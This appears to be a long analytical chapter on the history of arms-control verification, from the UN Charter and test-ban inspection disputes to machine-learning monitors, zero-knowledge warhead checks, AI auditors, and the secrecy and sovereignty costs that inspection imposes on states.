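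The UN Charter of 1945 provided for an international force. Article 43 obliges members to make troops available to the Security Council under agreements to be negotiated later. A committee of the five permanent members' military chiefs would direct the troops. Together the five could outmatch anyone else, but each could veto action against itself, so the system could not protect a country threatened by one of them.

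The military chiefs couldn't agree even on the smaller task. In 1947 the Americans wanted a force of about 20 divisions and the Soviets about 12. The Soviets also insisted that all five permanent members contribute equal forces of the same kinds, while the others wanted each to send what it had most of. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. The Council did support a war in Korea in 1950, but the troops fought under American command, and the resolutions passed only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting the meetings.

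The world federalists, a popular movement of the late 1940s, thought it was a mistake to coerce whole states. At a congress in Montreux in 1947, they called for a world government with its own armed forces, while nations would keep only the forces they needed for internal policing. Its laws would bind individuals, so a court could try the minister who ordered a bomb or the engineer who built it without anyone having to attack their country. Baruch had borrowed a little of this idea when he suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Nuremberg court was doing with Nazi leaders.

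The movement had real support for a time. In 1949, more than 100 members of the US House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make world federation an aim of foreign policy. Congress never adopted it, the Soviet government was hostile, and the Korean War made the idea look naive or disloyal to many Americans. The legal idea also did not solve the military problem, because police sent to arrest a minister would first have to get past his army.

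The American lawyer Grenville Clark and the Harvard international law professor Louis Sohn set out a detailed plan in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), which rewrote the UN Charter article by article. After two years of preparation, countries would abolish their armed forces over ten years and keep only lightly armed police. The UN would have a standing force of 200,000 to 600,000 volunteers and a part-time reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. No country could supply more than 3 per cent of the troops. A staff committee of officers from smaller countries would direct the force under a civilian council.

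Clark and Sohn wanted voting rules that no great power could dominate. Seats in the UN's General Assembly would depend roughly on population, with 30 each for the four largest countries and one each for the smallest. The Assembly would choose the council's seventeen members. No member would have a veto, but important decisions would need twelve votes, including a majority of the members from the larger countries and a majority of the rest.

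A force of that size could outmatch states only if all of them had really disarmed. A country that had hidden a few atomic bombs could have defied it, so Clark and Sohn allowed the UN to draw on nuclear weapons in an extreme emergency. No government took up the plan. The United States and the Soviet Union would each have had to accept being regularly outvoted in an organisation stronger than themselves.

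In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union endorsed a broadly similar arrangement when their negotiators, John McCloy and Valerian Zorin, agreed on principles for complete disarmament. Countries would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and would contribute troops to a UN peace force. Disarmament would proceed in balanced stages so that no country gained an advantage at any point, and inspectors could go wherever verification required, with no country able to veto their access. Under an American plan published that month, a UN force would grow until no state could challenge it.

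The agreement broke down over one sentence, which McCloy wanted so that inspectors could check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. Zorin refused and called this espionage. The Americans feared that a country could destroy a hundred missiles in front of inspectors and hide a hundred more, while Soviet officials feared that a full count would show the stronger side where to aim. In 1962 the Soviet Union also wanted Western, socialist and neutral officers to share command of the force. This would have protected each bloc from a biased commander, but the force probably could not have acted when the blocs disagreed.

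### What a machine could have changed

Inspection by machines would need far fewer than 300 people per plant, and a machine could apply an agreed penalty without waiting for a debate. Partiality would be harder to address, because the machine's builders would still have a nationality. Skobeltsyn would have had to believe that the inspection system was not American in practice, which he might have found as difficult with software as with an agency. Replacing the inspectors or the commander with machines would not have settled the disputes over sequence and the American lead, which were about what each country would give up and when.

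| Cause of failure | Where it appeared | Could a machine change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and staffing of inspection | Acheson-Lilienthal estimate of 300 inspectors for one plant | Yes, in principle |
| Slow response | Baruch's case against the veto | Yes, if states agree on the penalty beforehand and the machine has the means to apply it |
| Partial staff or commanders | Soviet distrust of a UN agency; dispute over command in 1962 | Only if rivals can check who built the machine and who controls it |
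| Inspectors revealing targets | Soviet refusals in 1946 and 1961 | Perhaps, if the machine can report a violation and keep everything else secret |
| Who goes first | Baruch and Gromyko; Davies | No. Each step would still cost the two sides different amounts |
| Who gives up the lead | American monopoly after 1945 | No. The leader must still prefer the treaty to its lead |
| Great powers unwilling to face a stronger force | Article 43; Clark and Sohn | No. They must agree to the force before it exists |
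| Governments that do not want a deal | Both sides by mid-1946 | No, except where fear of cheating is the reason |

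## Verification and what AI adds to it

Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violations, but a penalty can only be as sound as the evidence for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed on. This definition doesn't specify how good the checking has to be.

Detection probability is the chance that inspectors will discover a real violation, and a false alarm is a report of a violation that did not happen. Inspectors usually have to accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations, and vice versa, because treating more oddities as suspicious catches more violators but also leads to more accusations against the innocent. Inspectors must also discover a violation in time, since the discovery is of little use once the violator has built a bomb. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly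 enough for a bomb, and it aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing.

Inspectors may also find a violation without knowing who committed it, which is the problem of attribution. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear explosion. The US government has never publicly settled whether it was one or, if so, which country was responsible.

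Verification always leaves some doubt about compliance, so governments must decide how much to accept. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, told the US Senate in 1988 that verification was good enough if the United States could discover any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. By that standard, a treaty can be adequately verified even if small violations go undetected, but there is almost no room for such violations when a weapon allows breakout.

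In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn people who work on AI not to confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA inspectors work inside a state to check that its civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In arms control verification, states check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated. This can be very intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with sensors that detect nuclear tests. D and R's ban is an agreement between states, but inspectors looking for secret work in ordinary laboratories would have a job much like the IAEA's.

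### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Each could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. They had once asked for 20 visits a year, but by February 1963 they were asking for seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three, and believed that American officials had told the Soviets this would be enough.

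If each inspection had a 30% chance of catching a cheat, three inspections would all miss with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Three inspections would catch a cheat about 66% of the time, and seven about 92%.

How much this gap matters depends on what cheating is worth. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, D gets 3 if both states comply and 4 if it alone has the weapon. If D gets 1 when R catches it and builds the weapon too, cheating benefits D only if the chance of discovery is below one in three, so three inspections are more than enough. If sole possession were worth 11, deterring D would take a chance of discovery above 80%, which would require seven inspections. If it were worth 40, the threshold would be 95%, and even seven inspections would be too few.

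The quality of each inspection mattered at least as much as the number. If better access had raised the chance of catching a cheat to 60% per visit, three visits would have succeeded 94% of the time, more often than seven poor ones. The negotiators hardly discussed quality, because the Soviet side would not talk about how inspections would work until the Americans accepted its number. Panda and McKeon count definitions and mechanics among the most tedious and most critical parts of verification. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to measure the intensity of verification, also starts from the point that some tools are much stronger than others.

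The treaty the two governments signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, the only ones that seemed to need inspectors.

Verification went better in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later both governments ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Panda and McKeon recommend something similar for AI. They want experts to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange between verification specialists. They also say that domestic and international politics have been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, which leaves AI less to fix than if the main obstacle were technical.

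### Ten violators among ten thousand sites

Inspectors who win the right to visit must still choose where to go, and software can help most with that choice. Suppose a program screens 10,000 sites in R, of which 10 hide banned work, and it flags 95% of the violators and 1% of the innocent sites. On average it will flag 9.5 violators and 99.9 innocent sites, so fewer than one in ten flags will be correct.

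The program is accurate, but innocent sites outnumber guilty ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. Even if R complied perfectly, the program would produce about 100 flags, which a suspicious government in D could easily read as proof of a large secret programme.

The program is still very useful to an analyst, since it removes 99% of the sites from the list and keeps nearly all the violators. The same error rates would be disastrous in a machine judge, which would condemn more than ten innocent sites for each guilty one. A machine that carried out penalties automatically would also punish those innocent sites.

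A second test with the same error rates would narrow the 109 flagged sites to about 9 violators and 1 innocent site, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If one program mistakes a vaccine plant for a weapons plant because of its ventilation system, another program looking at the same photograph will probably make the same mistake, while an inspector who walks through the building may not. Running several AI systems on the same evidence therefore adds less certainty than collecting a new kind of evidence.

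The 95% figure is also too high if R knows how the program works. R would then put its secret work where the program is weakest, so the detection rate for deliberate cheating could be far below the average.

### Machine learning in existing regimes

The best-documented use of machine learning in treaty verification is at the organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty dates from 1996 and has not entered into force, but the organisation already runs more than 300 stations that record tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactivity. Its software must work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, and analysts correct the results.

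NET-VISA, a program by Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth, treats this as a probability problem. It starts with a statistical model of how often seismic events happen in each region, how their waves travel, and how often each station misses a signal or records noise. It then searches for the set of events that best explains everything the stations recorded. The program also lowers the probability that an explosion happened if a station that should have picked it up recorded nothing.

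The three researchers tested NET-VISA on the network's own data and reported in 2013 that it missed about 60% fewer events than the software then in use. It also found some events that the human analysts had missed. Since 2018 the organisation's analysts have used it as an additional scanner to suggest events for review. Most of these events are earthquakes. NET-VISA helps detect them, but the treaty leaves it to member states to decide whether any of them was a forbidden test.

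More recent work shows how an opponent might defeat such a network. In 2025, Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined whether earthquakes could hide explosions. Their detector picked up a buried 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time under normal conditions. The rate fell to 37% when the explosion's signals overlapped with those of an earthquake within about 250 kilometres and 100 seconds of it. A state could exploit this by waiting for an earthquake in a seismically active region.

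The IAEA, by contrast, collects far more images than its inspectors want to review. It has more than a thousand cameras in nuclear plants, and older review software flags any change in the scene, including a worker walking past or a light going on. Researchers at national laboratories have trained programs to recognise relevant objects, such as the casks that hold spent fuel. Training data is scarce because footage from nuclear plants is confidential and hardly any of it shows a real diversion. Sandia National Laboratories has partly worked around this by training programs on computer-generated images of uranium cylinders.

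In a 2017 academic test, Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri used a neural network to search satellite images of about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. Analysts who checked the network's suggestions finished about 80 times faster than analysts who searched by eye, with the same accuracy of about 90%. This was a favourable case, because missile sites of that type have a distinctive layout and China had made no special effort to disguise them from the program. A laboratory that looks like any other would be much harder to find.

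All of these programs stay on the lowest rung of the ladder. Secrecy is a separate problem for research on confirming that an object is a warhead without revealing its design.

### An AI verification system for biological weapons

The most ambitious official promise so far concerns the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Fakti's *The New Danger*, the convention has been in force since 1975 and has 189 members. It has never had an inspectorate, and Guthrie (2025), who writes daily reports on its meetings, calls it the only core treaty on weapons of mass destruction without a verification regime. One reason is that comparing how much material enters and leaves a plant, as nuclear inspectors can, works badly with living organisms, which reproduce and die.

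In 1993 the VEREX group of government experts identified 21 possible measures for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Guthrie says that nobody has examined the scientific side as thoroughly since. Governments then negotiated a binding protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. Tucker reports in *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification* that the Obama administration declined to reopen those talks in 2009. The U.S. government (2021) has told the other members that it would accept voluntary transparency measures with limited benefits, but that binding verification must provide "reasonable confidence" that states are keeping their core commitments.

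President Trump surprised diplomats on 23 September 2025 when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ..." *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders in The Trench, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on the subject, and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant."

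The United States explained its thinking in Geneva on 15 December, at a lunchtime event beside the convention's annual meeting. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed questions for discussion such as "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help governments fill in the voluntary reports that members exchange about their biological activities, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and trace their source, and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

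Most of these would help governments carry out the convention at home. DiNanno said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures," and he did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end of his speech. According to The Trench, the American speakers avoided a non-governmental organisation's questions about how to prepare AI for verification, make sure it works, and keep people's confidence in it. The United States also submitted no working paper to the negotiations that month.

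Experts objected mainly on technical grounds. The same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme. Fluegel reports both scepticism and enthusiasm about AI among specialists, but says that none of them expects it to close the verification gap alone. He still urged governments to treat the speech as a political opportunity and to use AI for more modest tasks, such as searching public sources for hints of secret programmes. Georgetown Security Studies Review similarly supports using AI to analyse large amounts of data quickly, provided that it builds on the convention's existing procedures.

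Fluegel warned in December 2025 that the opening might close without follow-up, and little in the next ten months suggested otherwise. A working group on strengthening the convention met in February and August 2026. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recorded broad agreement in February that the 2027 review conference should set up a further group to discuss compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to consider only Articles I and II, which ban members from developing or holding biological weapons and require them to destroy any they have, but many other delegations wanted a wider scope.

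The only working paper at the opening of the August session came from Iran and dealt with attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) mentions American questions about the phrase "legally-binding," but no American proposal for an AI system. By the end of the week, delegates had provisionally agreed on most of the verification section and about 93.5% of the whole text. No part of the text is binding until they agree on all of it, and any member can block agreement. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that only five negotiating days remained and that states were still deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology.

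Those five days begin on 7 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the last review conference, said he was still optimistic but that the process might collapse if the session failed. Success would produce only a group to discuss verification, not a working system. The US government may also lack the staff to design one. Citing The Washington Post, UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026) reports that the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the Biden presidency and, at times afterwards, nobody working only on biosecurity.

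### What better software cannot supply

An AI system for the convention would have little data to analyse. Members' reports are voluntary, inspectors have no right to visit laboratories, and nobody routinely collects samples. Software could read scientific papers, customs records and satellite images, but a competent secret programme would try to leave no evidence in any of them.

The same limit applies where inspectors do have rights. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites, while Iraq worked on a bomb partly in uninspected buildings at the same complex. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran cut back its cooperation, and the agency lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Better image review would not have helped in either case, because there were no images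 to review.

Biology also lacks the records that made NET-VISA possible. Seismologists can measure how often their software is wrong by testing it against many earthquakes and more than 2,000 nuclear explosions. Historians know of only a handful of secret biological weapons programmes, so nobody could reliably estimate what share of them software would detect or how many innocent laboratories it would wrongly accuse. A government that requires "reasonable confidence" would be right to ask for those estimates.

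Intent is another obstacle to verification. The convention's general purpose criterion bans biological agents unless a state holds them for a permitted purpose, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Software could estimate whether a plant's fermenters are much too large for the vaccine it claims to make, or whether its purchases match its published research. But a small quantity of a dangerous pathogen may suit both a vaccine project and the early stage of a weapon, and the difference lies in what officials plan to do next. Guthrie observes that doubling what governments spend on verification does not double their confidence in compliance, and that they must decide for themselves how much is enough.

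Analysts have sometimes resolved such doubts with physical evidence. When anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues, who could not investigate there until 1992, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The analysis was simple, but investigators had lacked access to the city and its people for 13 years.

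Finally, a verifier can be fed false data. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, replayed recordings of normal readings to the plant's monitoring system while the machines were spinning out of control. A state that hosts sensors on its own territory has far more opportunity than an outside hacker to falsify their readings. Its rival might also forge evidence to frame it. At the Geneva event in December 2025, a scientific adviser from the US Energy Department stressed that data quality would be critical to keeping AI tools trustworthy.

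Engineers can protect a camera with tamper-evident seals and have it sign each image cryptographically, so inspectors know that the picture came from that camera and that nobody altered it afterwards. The signature does not prove that the scene in front of the lens was genuine.

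## Inspecting without learning secrets

Soviet objections to American inspection plans in 1946 and 1961 reflected the transparency-security tradeoff, the risk that proving compliance will also help an attacker. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this tradeoff is the main reason states so rarely limit their weapons.

Coe and Vaynman apply Fearon's puzzle about war to arming, which is also expensive for both sides. The usual explanation for why states arm anyway is that each side fears secret cheating. They think this explains too little, because a state can dispel the fear by giving its rival enough access to check. So they ask why states refuse that access.

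### A floor and a ceiling

In their model, one state, R, may build a weapon, and another, D, may watch it. In each period R can secretly invest in the weapon at cost k, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone knows at once. If it fails, D still discovers the attempt with probability τ, which rises as R opens itself to inspection.

Let S be the value that both sides save by avoiding conflict, which D can use to reward R for complying. Let G be how much better off R would be with the weapon than after being caught. If the future counts almost as much as the present, R complies when

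[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Suppose λ and k are both 0.1, S is 2 and G is 9. The right-hand side is then 0.8, and R complies if D's chance of discovering a failed attempt is at least one in three. If the weapon were worth 18 to R, D would need a chance of about 83%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum chance of discovery the transparency requirement.

The security requirement limits how open R can be. D may learn from inspections where R's bases are or how well its army is equipped. Beyond some level of openness, D would gain more by using this knowledge to attack or outbuild R than by keeping the deal. If that level corresponded to a 60% chance of discovery, a deal would be possible in the first example with any chance of discovery between 33% and 60%. In the second, no deal would be possible, because R would have to be more open than it safely could be.

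Without the ceiling, a deal would always be possible, however much R wanted the weapon. D could watch R closely enough to learn of any cheating immediately, so D would be no worse off than if it had never signed. The tradeoff therefore creates a second commitment problem, because D cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. A machine enforcer that only punished R for building the weapon would do nothing to solve this problem.

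The width of the band depends on what inspectors must see and what else is nearby. Reactors and enrichment plants are few and large, so checking a ban on producing bomb material exposes relatively little. Checking a ban on turning that material into bombs might require visits to many military bases, since the work is quick and resembles ordinary explosives testing. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) finds that a technology needs more intrusive inspection if its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones. The secret laboratories that D worries about would be among the harder cases.

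### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman examine the case of Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors who searched either would have learned how to reach him while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

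The recordings are good evidence that the tradeoff influenced Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman's further claim, that the 2003 war would not have happened without the tradeoff, is harder to establish, because American leaders had wanted Saddam gone for years.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years, but factories making civilian aircraft could switch quickly to bombers. Britain refused the inspections that limits on land and air forces would have required. British ministers feared that France would see how few weapons Britain had and stop believing Britain's promise of protection against Germany.

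In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not safely accept them itself. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor checked whether each departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the remaining risk acceptable.

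These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but it is unknown how much of that spending the tradeoff caused. Other causes also matter. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book traces some agreements to uncertainty about domestic politics, such as a change of leader.

### Better monitors are also better spies

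Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that software that finds more violations will not necessarily help. She distinguishes between what a state can learn from outside its rival's borders and what it can learn only with the rival's consent. Better satellites help agreements because they add no new exposure, and if anyone can buy a picture of a base, its owner loses little by letting inspectors visit.

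She assesses equipment inside the rival's territory by how much demonstrable control it allows, meaning the host's ability to limit what it collects and know that the limit holds. A fixed camera allows a lot, because both sides can agree on its resolution and line of sight. A human inspector allows less, because the host can confiscate the inspector's notes but cannot find out what the inspector remembers, although everyone knows roughly how much a person can see.

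Vaynman rates AI the worst of the four technologies she examines. The host cannot tell what a learning system may extract from a harmless-looking image, and the inspecting state will not explain its algorithms because its armed forces use similar ones. She concludes that AI would probably make agreements less likely overall, even though it would help states watch each other from a distance. AI systems in 2021 were much less capable than today's, but her argument does not depend on their being weak, since a more capable system gives the host more to fear.

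The fear that inspections will expose secrets can break agreements even when both sides have approved the equipment. The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to photograph one another's territory from aircraft with agreed sensors. The United States left it in November 2020, after critics complained that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure.

### The information barrier

Nuclear scientists faced an acute form of the problem when they considered how to verify that warheads were being dismantled. Inspectors would need to know that an object was a real warhead, but its radiation reveals design details that the owner must keep secret.

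The first solution was the information barrier, a sealed device that measures a warhead and shows only whether it passed. The two sides first agree on properties of a genuine warhead, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The host puts the warhead, in a closed container, in front of a detector. Electronics inside a shielded box compare the reading with the agreed values and turn on a green or red light. The device then erases the measurement. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment of this kind from 1996 to 2002, but no treaty has used it.

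The host has reason to worry that the box secretly stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspectors have reason to worry that the host has rigged it to show green. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, add that the barrier makes the inspection system more complex, and so harder for either side to check.

### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

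Their alternative avoids recording the secret. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a method of convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace the method to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014) applied the idea to physical objects in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*.

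The protocol needs a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A neutron beam passing through it would produce an image on a detector behind it, much as X-rays do. The host works out this image privately and loads each detector with the image's complement. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the host can load a detector by exposing it to neutrons beforehand.

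Glaser and Goldston (2015) presented simulations in which the preload and the image were meant to total 5,000 counts at every point. If the reference warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through at one point, the host preloads 3,800 there. An identical warhead then brings the total to about 5,000, give or take roughly 70 from chance. The finished detector shows about the same count everywhere, so the inspector learns only that the two objects match. If the host has replaced some of the plutonium and 2,000 neutrons get through, the total is 5,800, far more than chance would explain.

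The host might try to cheat by preparing a special preload to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector waits until the host has prepared all the detectors, then chooses at random which one goes with which object. A cheating host has a one-in-two chance of getting through each round and a one-in-32 chance of getting through five. The system also avoids electronics that either side could tamper with or use to snoop. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a version that a Princeton team later built and tested on metal objects instead of warheads.

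*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and other weapons scientists at Sandia National Laboratories, found the random choice valuable but identified several weaknesses. One is that matching objects could all be empty containers, so the method works only if the reference warhead is real. Later papers, including *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), suggest picking the reference at random from deployed weapons, because a state is unlikely to keep fakes on its missiles.

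The Sandia team's other main worry was that errors could leak an honest host's secrets. If the object is slightly out of position, its edges show up in the result, and if the neutron source fails, the inspector sees the preload itself. Even if the host passes every test, errors too small to notice in one test could reveal part of the design after many, if inspectors kept the results.

In 2025 the South China Morning Post reported on a scheme from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that adds deep learning to this approach. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated bomb components, some with weapons-grade uranium and others with substitutes such as lead. A polythene wall with 400 holes between the warhead and the detector would scramble the warhead's shape while letting through enough radiation for the network to classify it.

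Success on simulated components does not show how the network would perform on a real warhead, or on a fake its designers had not anticipated. The network also has some of the same problems as information barriers. Inspectors can count bubbles themselves, but they cannot easily check why a network produced a given result, and a network trained on real designs might retain some information about them.

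### An inspector that forgets

Each of these devices checks one thing about one object already in front of it. D needs to know whether R has a secret programme anywhere, and neither state yet has a weapon that could serve as a reference. To find out, D would need an inspector that could read laboratory records, purchase orders and staff lists, most of which R has good reasons to keep private.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines an AI auditor for such inspections in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. The two parties hire the auditor jointly and agree on the questions it will answer. It reads all of the inspected party's data and requests anything important that seems to be missing. It then sends both parties the same report, with its conclusions and an assessment of whether it had good access and whether anyone tried to mislead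 it. Afterward, the operator deletes the data from the auditor's servers.

Forethought connects the design to "structured transparency", a term used by the engineer Eric Drexler, who developed the idea with Andrew Trask and others in 2020. They began with what they called the copy problem: someone who hands over information can no longer control its use. Often the owner must also hand over much more than the recipient needs, because the relevant fact is bundled with others. Structured transparency arranges the flow of information so that the recipient gets the answer without the other facts, and both sides can check that it is correct and came from genuine data.

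The AI auditor could widen the band because it separates how much the inspector sees from how much D learns. To reach the 83% chance of discovery in the earlier example, human inspectors might need access that R could never safely grant. The auditor could have the same access while D received only a few lines of text. D would then be much surer of catching a violation without gaining much military advantage. Saddam could have let such a system search his palaces without revealing their layout to the CIA, provided he believed that it would forget what it saw.

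Coe and Vaynman described a third party that would see everything and reveal only whether the state was complying, which would in principle avoid the tradeoff. In practice, states may doubt that the third party is impartial or fear that a rival will infiltrate it, as happened in Iraq. Software has an advantage over a human third party because its operators can erase its memory, but only if each side can confirm that they have done so and that the device is genuine.

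Some exposure would remain. R would have to gather its most sensitive records where one system could read them, which would make that system the best target for espionage in the country. Some answers are themselves secret, as when an agreement requires a state to disclose where its missiles are. And a government may object to outsiders having authority over its laboratories even if they learn nothing there.

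Forethought considers this the least achievable of the six technologies it describes, because the most useful versions would need to be very reliable. It suggests starting with legal and financial audits, where a mistake would lose money rather than start a war.

### What the answers give away

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. A questioner who can choose each question after hearing the last answer needs only twenty answers to pick out one item from more than a million. If D could ask whether the auditor had found anything relevant in the northern half of R, then in the north-east, and so on, it could locate a secret base from the answers alone. The two states would therefore need to fix the questions in advance and limit how often D could ask them.

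The form and timing of the report could also reveal secrets. D might infer from a long delay that a site held an unusual number of classified files. Forethought's design includes a statement about access, and if it mentioned that R had withheld one building's records, D would learn which building to watch. A report in a fixed format, delivered on a fixed date, would reveal less, but it would also explain less, which matters most when the auditor reports a violation.

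Other governments would want to see the evidence before they punished R. Releasing it would expose R's secrets, perhaps including some unrelated to the violation, but if the auditor withheld it, those governments would have to act on a machine's conclusion alone. The Sandia review identified a related mismatch in the warhead protocol. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof is supposed to convince only the person who takes part in it, whereas the parties to a treaty usually need to convince others as well.

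### A staged environment

R might also forge an archive and let the auditor read all of it. Vaynman warned in 2021 that states could use AI to generate false images and reports, and that a state's own declarations would be poor training data for software meant to catch it lying. Forethought recommends building prototypes that try to tell real environments from counterfeit ones and measuring how often they succeed.

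A forger has to keep many records consistent. A fake vaccine laboratory needs staff who pay taxes, suppliers whose delivery records match its own, and an electricity bill that fits its equipment. Capable AI makes this consistency easier to check, but also easier to fake. If R obtained a copy of the auditor, it could test the forgery on the copy and correct it until the copy found nothing wrong.

The warhead protocol suggests a partial defence. If the auditor could choose which servers or buildings to examine only after R had finished preparing, R would have to forge everything convincingly instead of a few showpieces. Checking R's evidence against sources it does not control, such as satellite images and foreign suppliers' records, would make forgery harder still. Neither method would help much if R kept its secret programme out of the archive and bought nothing abroad.

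### Better analysis on both sides

Even if the auditor works perfectly and D receives only short, honest answers, D's intelligence service will combine them with everything else it knows. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better AI analysis improves this collateral inference as well as detection, and that this could make agreement harder.

His example is a treaty under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a certain size. A series of reports that each confirm compliance might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with power use, hiring and satellite images, the reports could show how fast a country could pool its computers in an emergency. The inspected state must also consider what future systems may infer from data collected today.

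Daley expects a feedback loop in which the inspected state, afraid of what a monitor could infer, restricts what it shares. This leaves more doubt about its compliance, which opponents of the treaty use to demand stricter verification, and those demands increase the state's fear. A better monitor could therefore narrow the range of possible deals.

Daley is right that a treaty cannot limit what intelligence services infer from other sources. But the effect on the band could go either way. Better analysis of outside sources also helps D detect violations without inspections, so some agreements would need no access at all. And if D can already work out most of what an inspection would reveal, the inspection does R little harm. The loop would be strongest where a compliance report gave D the missing information it needed to use what it already had. He gives no measurements of how common that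 is, so his argument remains a plausible conjecture.

Daley wants monitoring systems to have a property he calls filterability. Technical teams would test how much a system reveals beyond the compliance claim, including after repeated questions and in combination with other data, and would give the inspected state auditable records of what the system collected and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole inspection system could achieve filterability against a hostile state.

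## Sovereignty costs of inspection

A sovereignty cost is the authority over its own territory and decisions that a state loses by accepting outside inspection or enforcement. Suppose D and R hired an AI auditor that reported only whether each state was complying and then reliably forgot everything else. R's secrets would be safe, but R might still refuse to admit the auditor, because the auditor could demand to see any laboratory in the country and its finding could bring penalties that R's government had no part in choosing.

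In 2000, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal described sovereignty costs as ranging from an unwelcome outcome on a single issue, through the loss of authority over a whole area of policy, to deeper encroachments on the state. Bradley and Kelley (2008) quote this account in *The Concept of International Delegation*, but find the term somewhat misleading because signing a binding agreement is itself a use of sovereignty. R would also gain something, since the auditor would inspect D's laboratories too, and that may make the loss worth bearing.

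The sovereignty cost of inspection comes from what outsiders are entitled to do, separately from the secrecy cost of what they learn. One test is whether the state would still refuse inspection if it were certain that nothing could leak. Governments rarely answer this candidly, and objecting to espionage usually sounds better abroad than objecting to being told what to do.

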